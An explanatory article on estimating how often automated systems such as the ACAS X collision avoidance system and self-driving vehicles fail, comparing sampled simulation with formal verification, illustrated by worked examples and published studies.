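# Safety testing by sampled simulation, and the number of runs needed to find rare failures

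## What is safety testing by sampled simulation?

Safety testing by sampled simulation is a way to find out how, and how often, an automated system fails. Engineers connect the system's control software to a computer model of its surroundings, let the model produce random events such as gusts of wind or another driver's braking, and run the combination many times. They then examine the runs that ended in an outcome they had defined in advance as unsafe. Statisticians call the basic version direct, or crude, Monte Carlo. A plainer name is unguided sampling, because random events, including dangerous ones, occur only as often as the engineers assume they do in reality.

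Developers of aircraft collision avoidance systems, self-driving vehicles and robots rely on the method because real-world trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. Simulated operation can far exceed real operation. Waymo (2026), the driverless taxi company, reported nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on the road and billions of miles in simulation.

### The simulation loop

Every such test has a system under test, meaning the controller, vehicle or aircraft system whose safety is in question. It also has a stochastic simulator, a program that starts from the current state and draws a random next state of the system and its surroundings. The state is the full description of both at one moment: positions and speeds, for example, together with whatever the system's software holds in memory. A disturbance is a random influence from the surroundings during one time step. The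 test then repeats four operations:

1. The simulator draws a disturbance at random, for instance an error in a sensor reading.
2. The system under test receives its observations and responds with an action, such as braking.
3. The simulator combines the action with the disturbance and advances the state by one time step.
4. A check reports whether the new state counts as a failure. If it does, or if time has run out, the run ends. Otherwise the simulator draws the next disturbance.

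Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, ran a prototype of ACAS X, a system that instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, in a loop of this kind. The starting positions of the two aircraft came from a statistical model of encounters that researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar records of the national airspace. In each simulated second, the simulator drew the pilots' own steering at random, and a sensor model passed the other aircraft's distance, bearing and altitude to ACAS X, which then issued an instruction or did not. The simulated pilots obeyed a first instruction after five seconds. A run ended with a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, or after at most 50 steps. The US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied the prototype as compiled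 software with a hidden internal state, so the team tested it as a black box, meaning that they ran and observed it without using its inner workings.

Whoever builds the simulator also decides what in it is random. In the aircraft study, the sensors had no noise and the pilots always complied, so once an encounter had begun, only the pilots' steering was random. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck and makes the software's perception random instead. Another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane, and at every time step the simulator adds a random error to that vehicle's perceived position. A collision between the two counts as a failure.

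### States, runs and failures

Some notation makes these terms exact. Let sₜ be the state at time step t and xₜ the disturbance in that step. The simulator computes

sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, xₜ),

where f stands for everything that the system and its surroundings do in one step. All the chance sits in the disturbances, so the same starting state and the same sequence of disturbances always give the same run. A run, or trajectory, is the whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ from a starting state to an end.

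The disturbance model P(xₜ | sₜ) gives the likelihood of each disturbance in the current state. Engineers build it from expert judgement or fit it to data. Lee and colleagues assume that the draws in different steps are independent of one another, in which case the likelihood of a whole sequence of disturbances is a product:

P(x₀ | s₀) × P(x₁ | s₁) × … × P(xₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁).

A failure is a run that enters F, the set of states that the testers have declared unsafe. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a failure as the violation of a safety property, a statement that a certain bad event will not occur. One failing run refutes such a statement. Testers choose F by judgement, and their choice affects the results. For example, if F includes near mid-air collisions, a run can count as a failure even though the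 aircraft never collide. A yes-or-no check also counts a graze the same as a high-speed impact. Warner and colleagues recorded the squared relative speed at impact as a separate measure of severity.

A failure mode is a group of failures that happen in the same way. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example in which a controller balances a pendulum upright against random pushes, and a run fails when the pendulum tilts more than 30 degrees. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, so there are two failure modes. Modes are harder to separate in real systems. Lee and colleagues sorted the near mid-air collisions of ACAS X by hand and found, among others, a group in which the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to the first instruction. They also found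 that an encounter seldom had a single cause. A sharp turn or an earlier climb usually contributed as well, so the analyst must partly choose where to draw the borders between modes.

The failure probability, p, is the chance that one run ends in failure when the simulator draws its disturbances from the assumed model. In symbols,

p = E[1{the run enters F}],

where the expression in braces counts as 1 for a failing run and 0 for any other, and E is the average over all runs, each weighted by its likelihood.

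p therefore depends on both the system and the assumed surroundings. Lee and colleagues reproduce official figures for one version of ACAS X on several sets of simulated encounters. On a set of almost six million encounters from the Lincoln Laboratory model, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 1.7 in 10,000. On another set, of 100,000 encounters, the same software had a probability of about 1.9 in 100, more than a hundred times higher. Neither figure is the risk per flight, because most flights never involve an encounter of this kind. A failure probability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as a run and where the runs come from.

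### A car-following example

We can work out the arithmetic by hand in a much smaller case. One car follows another with a gap of six units. Each second, the leading car brakes hard with probability 0.1, independently of what it did before. If it brakes hard, the gap shrinks by one unit; otherwise, the following car restores the gap to six. The cars collide when the gap reaches zero.

Here the state is the gap, a whole number from zero to six. The disturbance is whether the leader brakes hard, and the system under test is the following car with its rule for recovering distance. The set F contains only one state, a gap of zero.

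Take a run of six seconds that starts with the full gap. Only six hard brakes in a row lead to a collision. A run with five hard brakes and one quiet second ends safely, whichever second is the quiet one. The probability of failure is therefore

p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1^6 = 0.000001,

or one in a million.

The example leaves out nearly everything about real driving, but as in real failures, the danger comes from a sequence of events that are not alarming individually. An overview of the field from Stanford AI Lab describes a test of an adaptive cruise control system, the real counterpart of the following car. The failures in that test involved complex motion of the vehicle in front, which ordinary sampling would rarely have produced.

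### Three different aims

Corso and colleagues distinguish three goals of testing in a simulator. Falsification is the search for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest likelihood under the disturbance model. Failure probability estimation is used to estimate p, the total probability of all failing runs.

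In the six-second car example, only one sequence fails, so finding it achieves all of these aims. It is also the most likely failure, and its likelihood is the failure probability. The pendulum can fall left or right, so the aims require different results. A single fall to the left is enough for falsification, and the most likely failure is one particular fall in one direction. An estimate of p has to include falls in both directions, so a method that never sampled falls to the right would miss part of the risk.

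When disturbances vary continuously, as an aircraft's turn rate does, even the likelihood of the most likely failure does not indicate the size of p. Lee and colleagues report a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for one near mid-air collision. This density is for one exact path among infinitely many similar ones. It can help rank paths, but it is not the probability of a collision.

The aims also serve different people. An engineer who wants to repair a fault can start from any failing run, and falsification supplies one. But falsification tools usually cover only a limited part of the failure space, according to *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026). An authority deciding whether a system may enter service needs to know how often it fails, so Corso and colleagues connect failure probability estimation with acceptance and certification.

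### Why the likelihood of a failure matters

Without a random model of the surroundings, testers could still search the physically possible disturbances for a combination that defeats the system, but they would nearly always find one. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane too late for any controller to avoid a collision. *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, a Stanford thesis, likewise holds that testers can almost always force a failure. If so, the fact that a failing run exists is of little use to a designer, and the run's importance depends on how likely it is.

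In some of the near mid-air collisions that Lee and colleagues found in their tests of ACAS X, two aircraft were flying level at different altitudes and were about to pass each other when one suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other. The pilots' delay in responding and the limits of the aircraft left too little time for any instruction to help. Designers could make ACAS X intervene earlier in such situations, but pilots would then receive more alerts overall. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often pilots fly like that, which is hardly ever.

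In a similar case from the truck study, Warner and colleagues counted nine collisions in 300 runs that a guided method had steered towards danger. In four, the truck would have had to brake harder than it physically could, and the team classed these as unavoidable. They attributed the other five to the planner, the part of the software that chooses the truck's path. A count of nine alone would not show this difference. However, a collision's likelihood is separate from whether it could have been avoided, and a planner with more accurate information about the other vehicle might have kept out of some of the "unavoidable" situations altogether.

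The results of these tests depend on the disturbance model, which can be wrong. Lee and colleagues judged that the sudden vertical manoeuvres were even rarer in reality than in their model. Their simulator also omitted the early traffic alerts that make pilots aware of nearby aircraft before any instruction arrives. Warner and colleagues treated their noise model as an upper limit that a safety specification might allow, rather than measuring the errors of a real sensor. They reasoned that a sensor within the limit should do no worse.

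### The claim about sampling

Lee and colleagues compare the method with formal verification, which means proving or exhaustively checking that a mathematical model of a system satisfies a stated property. Sampling, they write, "trades completeness in favor of scalability". A successful proof is complete because it covers every run the model allows, so it can establish that no failure exists. Sampling covers only the sampled runs, but it works on systems too large and intricate for proof, because simulators "only require the ability to draw samples of the next state". The tester needs no equations for f and no list of possible states, and can place the actual control software inside the loop, as the ACAS X team did.

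Unguided sampling does not favour failures, so the right disturbances have to come up in the right order by chance. Lee and colleagues warn that this can take "a very large number of simulations". In the truck study, Warner and colleagues spent more than 26 hours on 2,000 unguided runs and saw no collisions.

Lee and colleagues make the claim while introducing adaptive stress testing, a competitor to unguided sampling that uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure. They therefore had good reason to emphasize how much computing unguided sampling needs. They also put no figure on "very large", so a tester cannot tell whether a given system needs an afternoon of computing or years.

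## Why simulate a system instead of proving it safe?

If engineers could prove that no run ends in failure, they would not need to count failing runs. They have several methods for finding such proofs, all of which work on a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings. The car-following example is small enough to show what each method does.

### How the formal methods work

Model checking exhaustively searches a model with a finite number of states. The program begins at the permitted starting states, follows every possible transition and records each state it reaches. If the search finishes without entering F, the set of unsafe states, no run of the model can fail, however long it lasts. If the search enters F, the program prints the route as a counterexample. For the two cars, the search finds the seven gaps from six down to zero and returns the failing sequence of six hard brakes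 in a row, without accounting for how unlikely that sequence is.

Probabilistic model checking attaches a probability to each transition and calculates p directly. Suppose the run lasts 12 seconds instead of six. Six hard brakes in a row can end in the sixth second, with probability 0.000001. They can also end in any of the six later seconds, but then a quiet second must come immediately before them, so each of these cases has probability 0.9 × 0.000001. The total is 6.4 in a million. A model checker computes this total from a table with one entry for each gap in each second, and the result has no sampling error because the calculation uses no random numbers.

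Theorem proving replaces the search with an argument. In the car example, the gap always equals six minus the number of hard brakes since the last quiet second, until the cars collide. This holds at the start, and if it holds in one second it holds in the next, so it holds throughout the run. A collision therefore needs six hard brakes in a row, however long the run lasts. The same argument works for a gap of six million units, where a search would have far more states to visit. However, Lee and colleagues point out that a failed attempt at a proof does not settle whether the property is true. The property may be false, or the software may have failed to find a proof.

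Reachability analysis starts with the set of all possible starting states, calculates a set that contains every state the system could occupy one step later, and repeats the calculation from that new set. In the car example, the gap lies between five and six after one second and between one and six after five seconds, so no five-second run can fail. After six seconds the range includes zero. The method suits continuous motion, where the states can't be listed because a position can take infinitely many values. The calculated sets are then usually simple shapes, such as boxes, that are slightly too large. If every box up to a given time stays clear of F, the system is guaranteed to be safe up to that time, but a box that touches F may be a false alarm.

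### Why large systems resist proof

A model with ten variables, each of which can take 100 values, has 100^10, or 10^20, states. A computer that checked a billion states per second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all, and an eleventh variable would multiply that time by 100. Ten variables are too few even to describe the positions and velocities of two aircraft in three dimensions, which take twelve. Sensor errors, pilots' reaction times and the software's memory add more.

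A system can have a very large number of states and still be proved safe. Engineers routinely verify circuits with more than 10^20 states, because a compact formula can describe many states at once. This works when the states follow a regular pattern, but the decisions of many modern control systems do not.

ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system from the previous section, is an example. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) explains that its designers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move instead of writing rules for when a pilot should climb or descend. A computer then worked out which instructions would minimise near mid-air collisions while limiting unnecessary alerts. The results are scores in a large table, which the software uses in flight. Neighbouring entries can differ arbitrarily,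 so nobody can check one part of the table and infer the rest by symmetry.

Neural networks present a similar problem. In a common design, each unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it has two modes. A network with only 300 of these units has up to 2^300 combinations of modes, roughly 10^90. Corso and colleagues wrote in 2020 that analysts could prove properties of small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large for the techniques of the time.

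A second difficulty with neural networks, which faster computers would not remove, is stating precisely what to prove. A driving system that uses cameras receives pixels, and nobody has a formula that picks out exactly the images that contain a pedestrian. A statement such as "the car brakes whenever the camera shows a pedestrian" is therefore not yet precise enough to prove. A simulator avoids this problem because it places the pedestrian in the scene, so it has the true positions of the pedestrian and the car and can check for a collision without interpreting any image.

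Software is also harder to prove safe when it arrives only as a binary, meaning compiled machine code. The compiler has removed most of the names and structure that help a human reader, so a proof has to start from the effect of each machine instruction on the processor and its memory. Such proofs are still possible. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program compiled for x86, the most widely used family of desktop and server processors. Leip also notes that a proof about the binary applies to the running program without assuming that the compiler has no bugs, as a proof about source code must.

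### What researchers proved about ACAS X

Jeannin and colleagues worked with the ACAS X development team, with sponsorship from the US Federal Aviation Administration. They accepted from the start that no proof could rule out every near mid-air collision, because no instruction will help two aircraft that are flying head-on at the same altitude and are already too close to manoeuvre. They therefore looked for the conditions under which an instruction guarantees safety.

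Jeannin and colleagues first calculated a safe region for each instruction. In their model, a descending pilot who obeys "Climb at 1,500 feet per minute" pulls up with at least a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, then climbs at 1,500 feet per minute or faster. These minimums give a lowest possible flight path. The team surrounded every point on the path with a flat cylinder, 500 feet in radius and extending 100 feet above and below, the dimensions that define a near mid-air collision. The climb is safe if the other aircraft stays below or to the side of all these cylinders. The team wrote the region's boundary as a formula, with the speeds, accelerations and reaction times left as variables.

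Next, they proved that instructions chosen from these regions prevent near mid-air collisions. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with separate decisions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives a compact form of one such theorem:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

The starting conditions on the left side are some simple facts about the constants (init) and the requirement that the current instruction is in its safe region (L). The square brackets mean "after every possible execution of what is inside". Inside them, the system either issues a new instruction that passes the test L or keeps the old one (skip). The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. The star means that these steps can repeat any number of times. The conclusion, nocol, is that there is no collision.

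This theorem concerns an idealised system that issues only safe instructions. To find out whether ACAS X does so, Jeannin and colleagues compared its score table with the safe regions. The table's grid had 187 angles, 37 relative horizontal speeds, 101 horizontal distances, 25 vertical speeds for each of the two aircraft, 45 vertical distances and 33 states of the current instruction, for a total of 648,591,384,375 points. The team checked them all, except for a recently added instruction for encounters with several aircraft. They could do this because the theorem already covered the infinitely many possible futures from each point, so each check needed only arithmetic.

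With a pilot delay of three seconds, 97.7% of the points were either safe or had no safe alternative instruction. At the remaining 2.3%, about 15 billion points, ACAS X gave an instruction that the team could not prove safe, although a provably safe alternative existed. In one such case, which the team found by assuming an immediate pilot response, two aircraft were due to cross in altitude when ACAS X issued "Do Not Climb". The pilot levelled off, putting the aircraft on a collision course, and they had a near mid-air collision about 20 seconds later. The team traced the problem mainly to inaccurate horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began to improve that component.

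The 2.3% is a share of grid points, not a probability of failure. The grid is finer where the aircraft are vertically close, and the count gives a configuration that occurs daily the same weight as one that may never occur. Many of the 15 billion points are also false alarms, because the model assumes that the pilot follows one instruction forever, whereas ACAS X can strengthen or reverse its instruction a few seconds later. ACAS X is not necessarily safe at the other 97.7% of points either, since they include those where no instruction would be safe.

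The study assumed that the sensors were perfect, that neither aircraft turned, and that the other aircraft flew in a straight line at constant speed with no avoidance system of its own. The comparison omitted the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight, for example near the ground. It also covered only the grid points, although the software interpolates between them and can produce an instruction that is not the best one at any neighbouring point. Later work relaxed some of these limits. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* extends the proof to subsequent instructions, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game.

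Lee and colleagues, in their review of the field, classify two 2016 studies as probabilistic model checking, one by Gardner and colleagues and the other by von Essen and Giannakopoulou. Unlike the theorem, this method can give the probability of a near mid-air collision. But it requires a model with discrete states, so analysts must divide altitude, speed and time into steps and supply a probability for everything the pilots might do. The result is exact for that simplified model. It does not cover movements that the steps are too coarse to represent, or parts of the software that the model omits.

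### Does the argument for simulation hold?

Unlike a proof, sampling does not cover every possible case, and Corso and colleagues note that covering them all by sampling alone could require an infinite number of runs. But a simulator can use a model that is too complex to analyse mathematically. Jeannin and colleagues could reduce a three-dimensional encounter to two dimensions only because both aircraft held straight courses over the ground. Simulating a turning aircraft takes only a little more arithmetic. The number of variables also matters less, because it does not affect the sampling error of an estimated failure probability.

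Simulation and proof both depend on a model of the system's surroundings. Simulation allows more freedom in choosing that model, and the work on ACAS X shows how much of that freedom was used in one simulation in practice.

| | Proof and table check (Jeannin and colleagues) | Simulation (Lee and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Two | Two or three |
| Motion of the other aircraft | Straight line, constant speed | Random turns, climbs and accelerations |
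| Sensors | Perfect | Modelled, but without noise |
| Pilot's response | Always obeys; up to five seconds' delay in the model, none or three seconds in the table check | Always obeys, after five seconds for a first instruction |
| Part of ACAS X examined | Score table, at its grid points | Compiled prototype, including its hidden state |
| Cases covered | Every case the model allows, at every grid point examined | Only the encounters simulated |

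The simulation was less realistic than the general argument suggests. Its sensors were as accurate and its pilots as obedient as those in the proof, but it let the other aircraft move more freely and used the actual software. These advantages affected the results. The 2015 theorem cannot cover the sudden vertical manoeuvres that Lee and colleagues found, because it assumes that the other aircraft never changes speed. The table check, however, included configurations so unusual that a random simulation might never reach them.

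A proof also has the advantage, which advocates of simulation tend to overlook, that it can hold even when engineers misjudge how often something happens. The theorem about ACAS X assumes limits on what pilots do, such as a maximum delay, but does not depend on how often they do it. If pilots react slowly twice as often as engineers believed, the theorem still holds as long as they stay within the limit, whereas a simulated failure probability would change.

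However, a method that ignores how often situations occur cannot rank its findings. The table check produced 15 billion counterexamples, and the development team could not treat them all as equally urgent. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) gives the example of a terrain warning system that sounds too late for a certain combination of altitude, rate of descent and distance to the ground. Engineers would still need to find out how often that combination occurs across the fleet.

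Engineers working on a system like ACAS X need frequencies for more than setting priorities. Some encounters end in failure whatever the system does, so the statement "no run ends in failure" is false, and better theorem proving can't make it true. It can be true that no near mid-air collision occurs if the encounter starts in a safe region and everyone behaves within the limits. How safe the system is in service then depends on how often those conditions fail, which engineers can estimate only with a probabilistic model or data from real flights.

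### What cheaper proofs change

Until recently, the work required to write proofs was a strong reason to prefer simulation. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to reduce this work. A model's nonsensical proofs do no harm, because a small, trustworthy checker rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again.

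Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, had by October 2026 proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic carried out the project with a company called Theorem, starting from existing fuzz tests, which are short programs that feed a library many varied inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Fuzzing resembles sampled simulation, though its inputs need not follow the frequencies of normal use.

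The project turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 tests and show that the compiled program exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, while 10^20 has only 21. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. OpenNET adds that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

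These bugs are good evidence against relying on sampling alone. They matter most in computer security, where an attacker can search for the one input that causes a crash and then use it every time, even if that input would hardly ever occur by chance. In traffic and aviation, disturbances such as gusts of wind are not chosen to exploit a control system's weak point, so the likelihood of a failure is a much better measure of the danger.

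The proofs also rule out program crashes, whereas a collision is a physical event. In the counterexample, the ACAS X software did not crash. It read the table correctly and gave the pilot the instruction that the table contained, "Do Not Climb". In the notation of the previous section, the function f advances the simulation by one step. It includes the response of the system under test, which is code, but also the pilots, the motion of the aircraft and the air around them. For these parts there is no program to verify, only a model that someone has to write and justify.

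Specialists in formal verification make a similar point about software in general. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the model, the assumptions and the property to prove. They write for Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in such work, so they have a commercial interest in this view. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about machine-written proofs but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs.

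If proofs took less effort, they could still replace some of the simulation done now. Before testing a collision avoidance system, for example, engineers could prove that its compiled software never crashes and always reads its table correctly. Simulated encounters would then need to test only whether the instructions are good. Analysts should also be able to attempt proofs about more complicated models of traffic, with turning aircraft and noisy sensors, though the results would apply to the real world only as far as those models do.

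### Combining proof and sampling

Jeannin and colleagues used proof and simulation together. They sorted their counterexamples into categories and turned some of them into simulation tests. For the spaces between grid points, they proposed looking for a proof first and using sampling to investigate the doubtful areas. They also discussed having the system check each instruction against the safe regions during flight and replace unsafe ones where possible. This check would extend the theorem's guarantee to real flights whenever the model's assumptions held.

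Statistical model checking borrows its language from formal verification and its evidence from sampling. Analysts write the safety property in temporal logic, a precise notation for statements about time. Corso and colleagues write the absence of a near mid-air collision as

□ ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100),

where d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances in feet. The formula means that at all times (□), it is not the case (¬) that both distances are below their limits. The software then draws random runs, checks the formula on each and estimates how often it holds. The same notation can express requirements with deadlines, for instance that an autonomous car reaches its destination within 100 seconds. Despite the name, the result is a statistical estimate and not a proof. Rare failures are as hard to find as in any other random simulation, and Ray and Thakkar note that the field has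 adopted methods that steer the sampling towards them.

Ray and Thakkar's method, DiSE, uses proof to reduce the number of runs. It divides a program's possible inputs into regions and uses a solver, a program that analyzes logical and arithmetic formulas, to check whether all inputs in a region give the same result. If the solver can prove that they do, the region needs no testing, and its probability can be calculated directly from the assumed distribution of inputs. DiSE runs the program only on random inputs from the remaining regions. The possible error consists of the statistical uncertainty in the sampled regions and the total probability of any regions neither sampled nor resolved by the solver.

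The car-following example shows why this can save so many runs. With unguided sampling, about one in 156,000 12-second runs ends in a collision. A simple argument proves that a run with fewer than six hard brakes is safe, and runs with six or more have a total probability of only about 0.00054. If the simulator draws only from these, about one in 85 ends in a collision. Multiplying that rate by 0.00054 gives the original failure probability of 6.4 in a million.

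Ray and Thakkar calculate how many runs a partial proof saves when testing a program that may fail at most once in a billion runs. Sampling alone would need about three billion runs without a failure to support this claim with 95% confidence. If a proof covers all but 0.1% of the probability, three million runs are enough, and if it covers all but a millionth, 3,000 are enough. These figures come from a formula, not an experiment. They also depend on the testers knowing the distribution of inputs exactly, which is a strong assumption for a claim about one failure in a billion.

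Ray and Thakkar tested 126 small programs from a software verification competition and measured how precisely each method determined the failure rate within a limited budget. DiSE gave an exact answer for 59 programs, a method that used proof alone did so for 51, and plain sampling did so for none. But plain sampling did better than DiSE on 62 of the 126 programs, and its typical margin of error was smaller. In a separate test, plain sampling also took less computation when the event occurred more than about once in a hundred runs. DiSE's advantage was clearest for rare events in a small, well-defined part of the input space.

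For now, DiSE handles only a narrow class of programs. Of the 601 programs originally in the competition set, Ray and Thakkar excluded 158 that used features such as pointers or decimal arithmetic, and another 147 that ran for too long. The current version also requires statistically independent inputs. The method can handle programs that use randomness by treating the random seed as another input. But DiSE could not currently analyse a flight or driving simulator, because these use decimal arithmetic throughout and repeat their calculations over many time steps.

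## What must a simulator be able to do?

For unguided sampling, a simulator must produce one possible next state from its current state. Over many draws, each next state must come up as often as the assumed model implies, but nobody needs to be able to calculate its probability. Unguided sampling only has to run the program, so it works with far more simulators than DiSE, which has to analyse the program's arithmetic and logic.

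### Drawing a next state

Unguided sampling needs a simulator that can draw the next state, but the simulator doesn't have to calculate that state's probability. Lee and colleagues use different symbols for the two operations. If we treat the system and its surroundings as one, the transition distribution P(s′ | s) gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′, and the sampler T(s) draws the next state from that distribution.

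The difference in work can be enormous. If the disturbances take separate values, the transition probability is a sum,

P(s′ | s) = Σ P(x | s), over every disturbance x for which f(s, x) = s′.

To calculate the probability of reaching s′, an analyst has to find all the disturbances that lead to it, but the simulator can draw a next state by picking one disturbance and computing f once.

In the car-following example, drawing the next gap and calculating its probability are both easy. From a gap of four, the next gap is three with probability 0.1 and six with probability 0.9. Suppose instead that the leading driver brakes according to a program that makes 30 random yes-or-no choices each second, about traffic lights, pedestrians and so on. The simulator still needs only those 30 choices to draw the next gap, but calculating that gap's exact probability could require going through 2^30 (about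 a billion) combinations.

A sampled simulation can include software that nobody could describe with a formula. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system, in the open-source driving simulator CARLA. OpenPilot interprets camera images with neural networks that Comma AI distributed only in compiled form. The team wrote a substitute camera driver that fed simulated images to the networks, and OpenPilot's planning software then steered a simulated car.

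Testing the whole system together exposed a kind of failure that tests of its parts would have missed. In one crash, direct sunlight blinded the camera. The networks' output correctly showed great uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software didn't allow enough for this and accelerated into that car. Norden and colleagues point out that neither part had failed badly on its own.

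### Three operations and a failure flag

A tester can carry out unguided sampling with three operations, which Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, define as follows:

- **Initialise** puts the simulator into a given starting state.
- **Step** advances the simulation by one time step and returns a failure flag, a yes-or-no value that shows whether the new state is in F, the set of unsafe states.
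- **IsTerminal** shows whether the run has ended, either in failure or because time has run out.

To estimate the failure probability, the tester initialises the simulator, calls Step until IsTerminal returns "yes", and adds one to a counter if the run ended in failure. After many runs, the estimate is the counter divided by the number of runs. The tester never has to look at the state. The failure flag has to be separate from IsTerminal because safe runs end too.

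Lee and colleagues kept the starting state of each aircraft encounter fixed while they searched it for failures. That suits a search, but estimating p across all encounters requires a fresh starting state for each run.

### Hidden state in the aircraft simulator

A single call of Step can run many components. In the ACAS X simulator, it runs the sensor model and the compiled software for each aircraft. The two copies of ACAS X also exchange messages so that they do not send both aircraft the same way. A pilot model then combines any instruction with the pilot's own intentions, and a motion model updates the aircraft's speed, position, altitude and orientation.

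The compiled software has functions to initialise it and advance it in time, but none to read or set its memory, which affects what happens next. Lee and colleagues explain that collision avoidance systems estimate how fast the other aircraft is climbing from a series of altitude readings in steps of 25 feet, because they cannot measure it directly. ACAS X could therefore give different instructions in two runs that reached identical positions and speeds by different routes. The pilot model also has a memory, which holds a queue of instructions the pilot has yet to carry out.

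Hidden state is a problem only when a tester wants to return to an earlier point in a run. It doesn't hinder unguided sampling, because the software updates its own memory as the run moves forward. The team could even swap ACAS X for TCAS, the older system it was due to replace, because the two had identical inputs and outputs.

### Returning to an earlier state

Suppose two aircraft are dangerously close after 40 seconds, and a tester wants to know what else could have happened from there. If the simulator exposes its full state, the tester can save a copy and restart from it. The ACAS X software does not allow this, so Lee and colleagues used the seed instead.

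A computer usually produces "random" numbers with a pseudorandom generator, a formula whose results look random but depend entirely on its seed. Lee and colleagues gave the simulator a new seed at every step, which fixed the disturbance in that step. The starting state and the list of seeds together fixed the whole run, so the list could identify the simulator's state even though that state was hidden. To return to second 40, they could initialise the simulator and replay the first 40 seeds. They could then start a new continuation by using a different seed for the next step.

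Replaying a run takes more computing time than restoring a saved state. If a tester wants 100 continuations of a 50-step run from step 40, a simulator that can restore its state needs 40 + 100 × 10 = 1,040 steps. Replaying needs 100 × 50 = 5,000 steps, because each continuation starts again from the beginning.

Seeds also give only indirect control. A tester can reuse a seed to repeat a disturbance or change the seed to get a different one, but cannot use seeds to make a gust slightly stronger, because even consecutive seeds, such as 1,000 and 1,001, produce unrelated gusts.

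One experiment suggests that this limitation need not matter much. In *Green Urban Mobility with Autonomous Electric Ferries*, Vatle, Eriksen and Mengshoel used a search program to look for failures in the collision avoidance system of a small passenger ferry. One version of the program had access to the vessels' positions and headings and could directly set the other vessel's speed and heading and the sensor errors. The other version could supply only seeds. In 50,000 runs each, the first version found 4,493 failures and the second found 4,035. However, the experiment covered only one type of scenario, with a single fast-moving vessel, and the failure counts do not show whether both versions found the same failure modes.

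Seed control also helps compare systems. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X in one simulator and TCAS in another, with the same seeds. The pilots in both flew identically until the two systems gave different instructions, so neither system faced easier encounters by chance.

### What further access makes possible

Seed control is one of several kinds of access that go beyond drawing a next state.

| Access | What the simulator must provide | What the tester can then do |
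|---|---|---|
| Next-state samples | A forward run and a failure flag | Estimate p by unguided sampling |
| Seed control | A way to set the seed behind every random draw | Repeat a run, return to an earlier state by replay, compare two systems under the same disturbances |
| Disturbance likelihoods | The value of P(xₜ \| sₜ) for each disturbance | Rank failures by likelihood; with control of the disturbances, also correct for drawing dangerous ones too often |
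| Saving and restoring state | A copy of everything in memory, including that of the system under test | Continue many runs from one dangerous moment without replaying them |
| Distance from failure | A number that shows how close a run came to failing | Tell a near miss from an uneventful run and search in its direction |
| Gradients | The rate at which that distance changes with each disturbance | Work out which small changes would bring a run closer to failure |

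Most methods that save runs need something from the lower rows. Importance sampling needs control of the disturbances and their likelihoods, splitting needs a measure of progress and a way to continue from a promising state, and adaptive stress testing uses likelihoods and usually a distance. Unguided sampling only needs a simulator that can draw the next state. Lee and colleagues remark that this is all a simulator need do, but their own method requires more, since their version of Step also returns the likelihood of the disturbance, a distance and the failure flag.

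A simulator can supply the likelihood of a disturbance much more easily than a transition probability. It draws the disturbance from a known distribution, so it can look up how likely that draw was. To compute the transition probability, it would also have to find every other disturbance that would have led to the same state.

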